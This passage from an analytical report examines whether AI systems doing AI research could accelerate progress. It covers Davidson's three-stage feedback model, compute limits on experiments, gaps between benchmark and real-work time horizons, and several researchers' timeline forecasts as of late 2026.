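Other evidence shows how much reinforcement learning can matter. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2024 on three measures but not on a fourth, built from a coding test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that compute for reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with compute for the first stage of training, and that once it has caught up, it can grow only as fast as total compute. Over a longer period, the burst of faster progress would then have brought the trend forward by less than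 a year.

METR saw internal data on both kinds of training and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its judgment deserves some weight, although outsiders can't examine the data. The next year should help distinguish the two explanations. Progress should continue at the new rate or slow down if the acceleration came from Anthropic adopting reinforcement learning late. If AI labour is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as better models do more of the research. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as rising in a roughly straight line since the break, but a year of noisy data cannot rule out a gentle upward curve.

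### When AI does the research

The trends in this report mostly come from a time when people did the research. Developers could not double their number of experienced researchers every few months, but they can run more copies of an AI system as soon as they have the chips, and they can upgrade every copy by training a better model. Better AI could do more research, which would lead to still better AI.

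Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. The larger effort makes AI more capable. Davidson asks whether the whole loop is strong enough to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

We can put the stages into the equation for algorithmic progress from the previous section. Let A be the gain from algorithms. If research labour grows as A^k, total effort grows as labour^s, and progress depends on effort and on how hard new ideas are to find, then

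growth rate of A ∝ A^(ksλ − b)

A large k means small improvements in AI add a lot of labour. If s is 1, adding labour alone works as well as adding both labour and computing power. If s is 0, adding labour is useless without more computing power. λ measures how much progress rises with effort, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if ksλ is greater than b, and more time if ksλ is smaller. The table starts with a doubling that takes eight months and shows the next few, assuming no increase in computing power.

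| Exponent, ksλ − b | Months for each doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 5.7, 4, 2.8, 2 | 22 months |
| 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 months |
| −0.5 | 8, 11, 16, 23, 32 | 90 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 27 months. That cannot happen, so the exponent would have to fall at some point, perhaps because experiments take a minimum time or few improvements remain. The equation does not determine when it would fall. In the last row, progress continues, but an initial burst from AI labour would fade unless developers kept adding chips or people.

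Davidson thinks METR's report should raise our estimates of all three stages, by different amounts. The first looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought a large increase in labour. The evidence on the third is a little stronger. Some of the speed-up came before AI could have caused it, which suggests progress was easier than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise the third estimate more, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

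That last argument is weaker if developers introduced reinforcement learning late. The resulting gain would show that one new method worked well, but developers can introduce that method only once, so the gain might be weak evidence of how much the next doubling of research effort will bring.

High benchmark scores also don't translate directly into research labour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months even if real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more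 slowly than the extrapolated horizons. These findings weaken forecasts that infer the arrival of automated researchers directly from benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up already under way, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on short tasks.

### How far computing power limits the loop

The second stage is the main point of dispute. Machine learning research requires experiments, and an AI system with many good ideas still has to test them. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that uses more of these systems may have fewer chips left for experiments.

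This can cap the speed-up. Suppose a project takes four days of thinking and programming and one day of computation for its experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 1.4 days instead of five, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes a day, so progress can't become more than five times as fast unless the experiments also become faster or researchers need fewer of them.

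Whitfill and colleagues took a stronger view in the main version of their forecast, which assumes that only computing power drives algorithmic progress. Evidence from Anthropic counts against that version. Davidson notes that progress there roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. If AI caused most of that speed-up, then extra labour can help even without faster growth in compute. But a twofold speed-up is compatible with a fivefold or tenfold limit, which Davidson still finds very plausible.

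Progress could also be limited if many new methods work only on larger training runs, because AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would either never discover those methods or be unable to use them. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Improvements to data may be easier for AI to speed up. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from changing the training text and testing what happened, which automated researchers could do many times over. These tests can use small models, but again the results may not carry over to large ones.

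Davidson concludes that acceleration on fixed hardware has become more likely but "could still go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it did not accelerate further. A forecast based on past rates could therefore give too late a date for human-level AI even without an intelligence explosion (runaway progress of this kind).

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

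Current forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about this loop. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the automation of research. Mowshowitz reports that, if the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd extrapolates the amount of research that AI does, so his forecast includes the recent acceleration, but it also assumes that the last and hardest parts will be no slower to automate.

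Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who studied training data with Han, changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. As in mathematics, AI developers can check many results automatically, since a lower loss is easy to recognise. But checking a proof takes little compute, while checking a new training method may require a large training run, so the comparison is strongest if compute is not scarce.

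Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In his 2025 estimate, described earlier, he assumed that the chance of finding a better learning algorithm depends on how much compute developers use. On that reasoning, more research labour brings the discovery forward only if it makes better use of the available compute.

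The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly improves itself. Mowshowitz thinks METR's twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. But by Naam's comparison, the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027* may therefore have underestimated how much AI would help researchers and greatly overestimated the length of the projects AI could complete alone. The AI Futures Project remains more confident than Davidson that progress will accelerate.

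*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the latest dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) said 2047. The panel answered before OpenAI published its loss series and METR reported on Anthropic. Its question was also much broader than Todd's. An AI system could automate most of the work at an AI company and still be worse than a good lawyer, teacher or manager, and falling short in just one such occupation would delay the panel's date.
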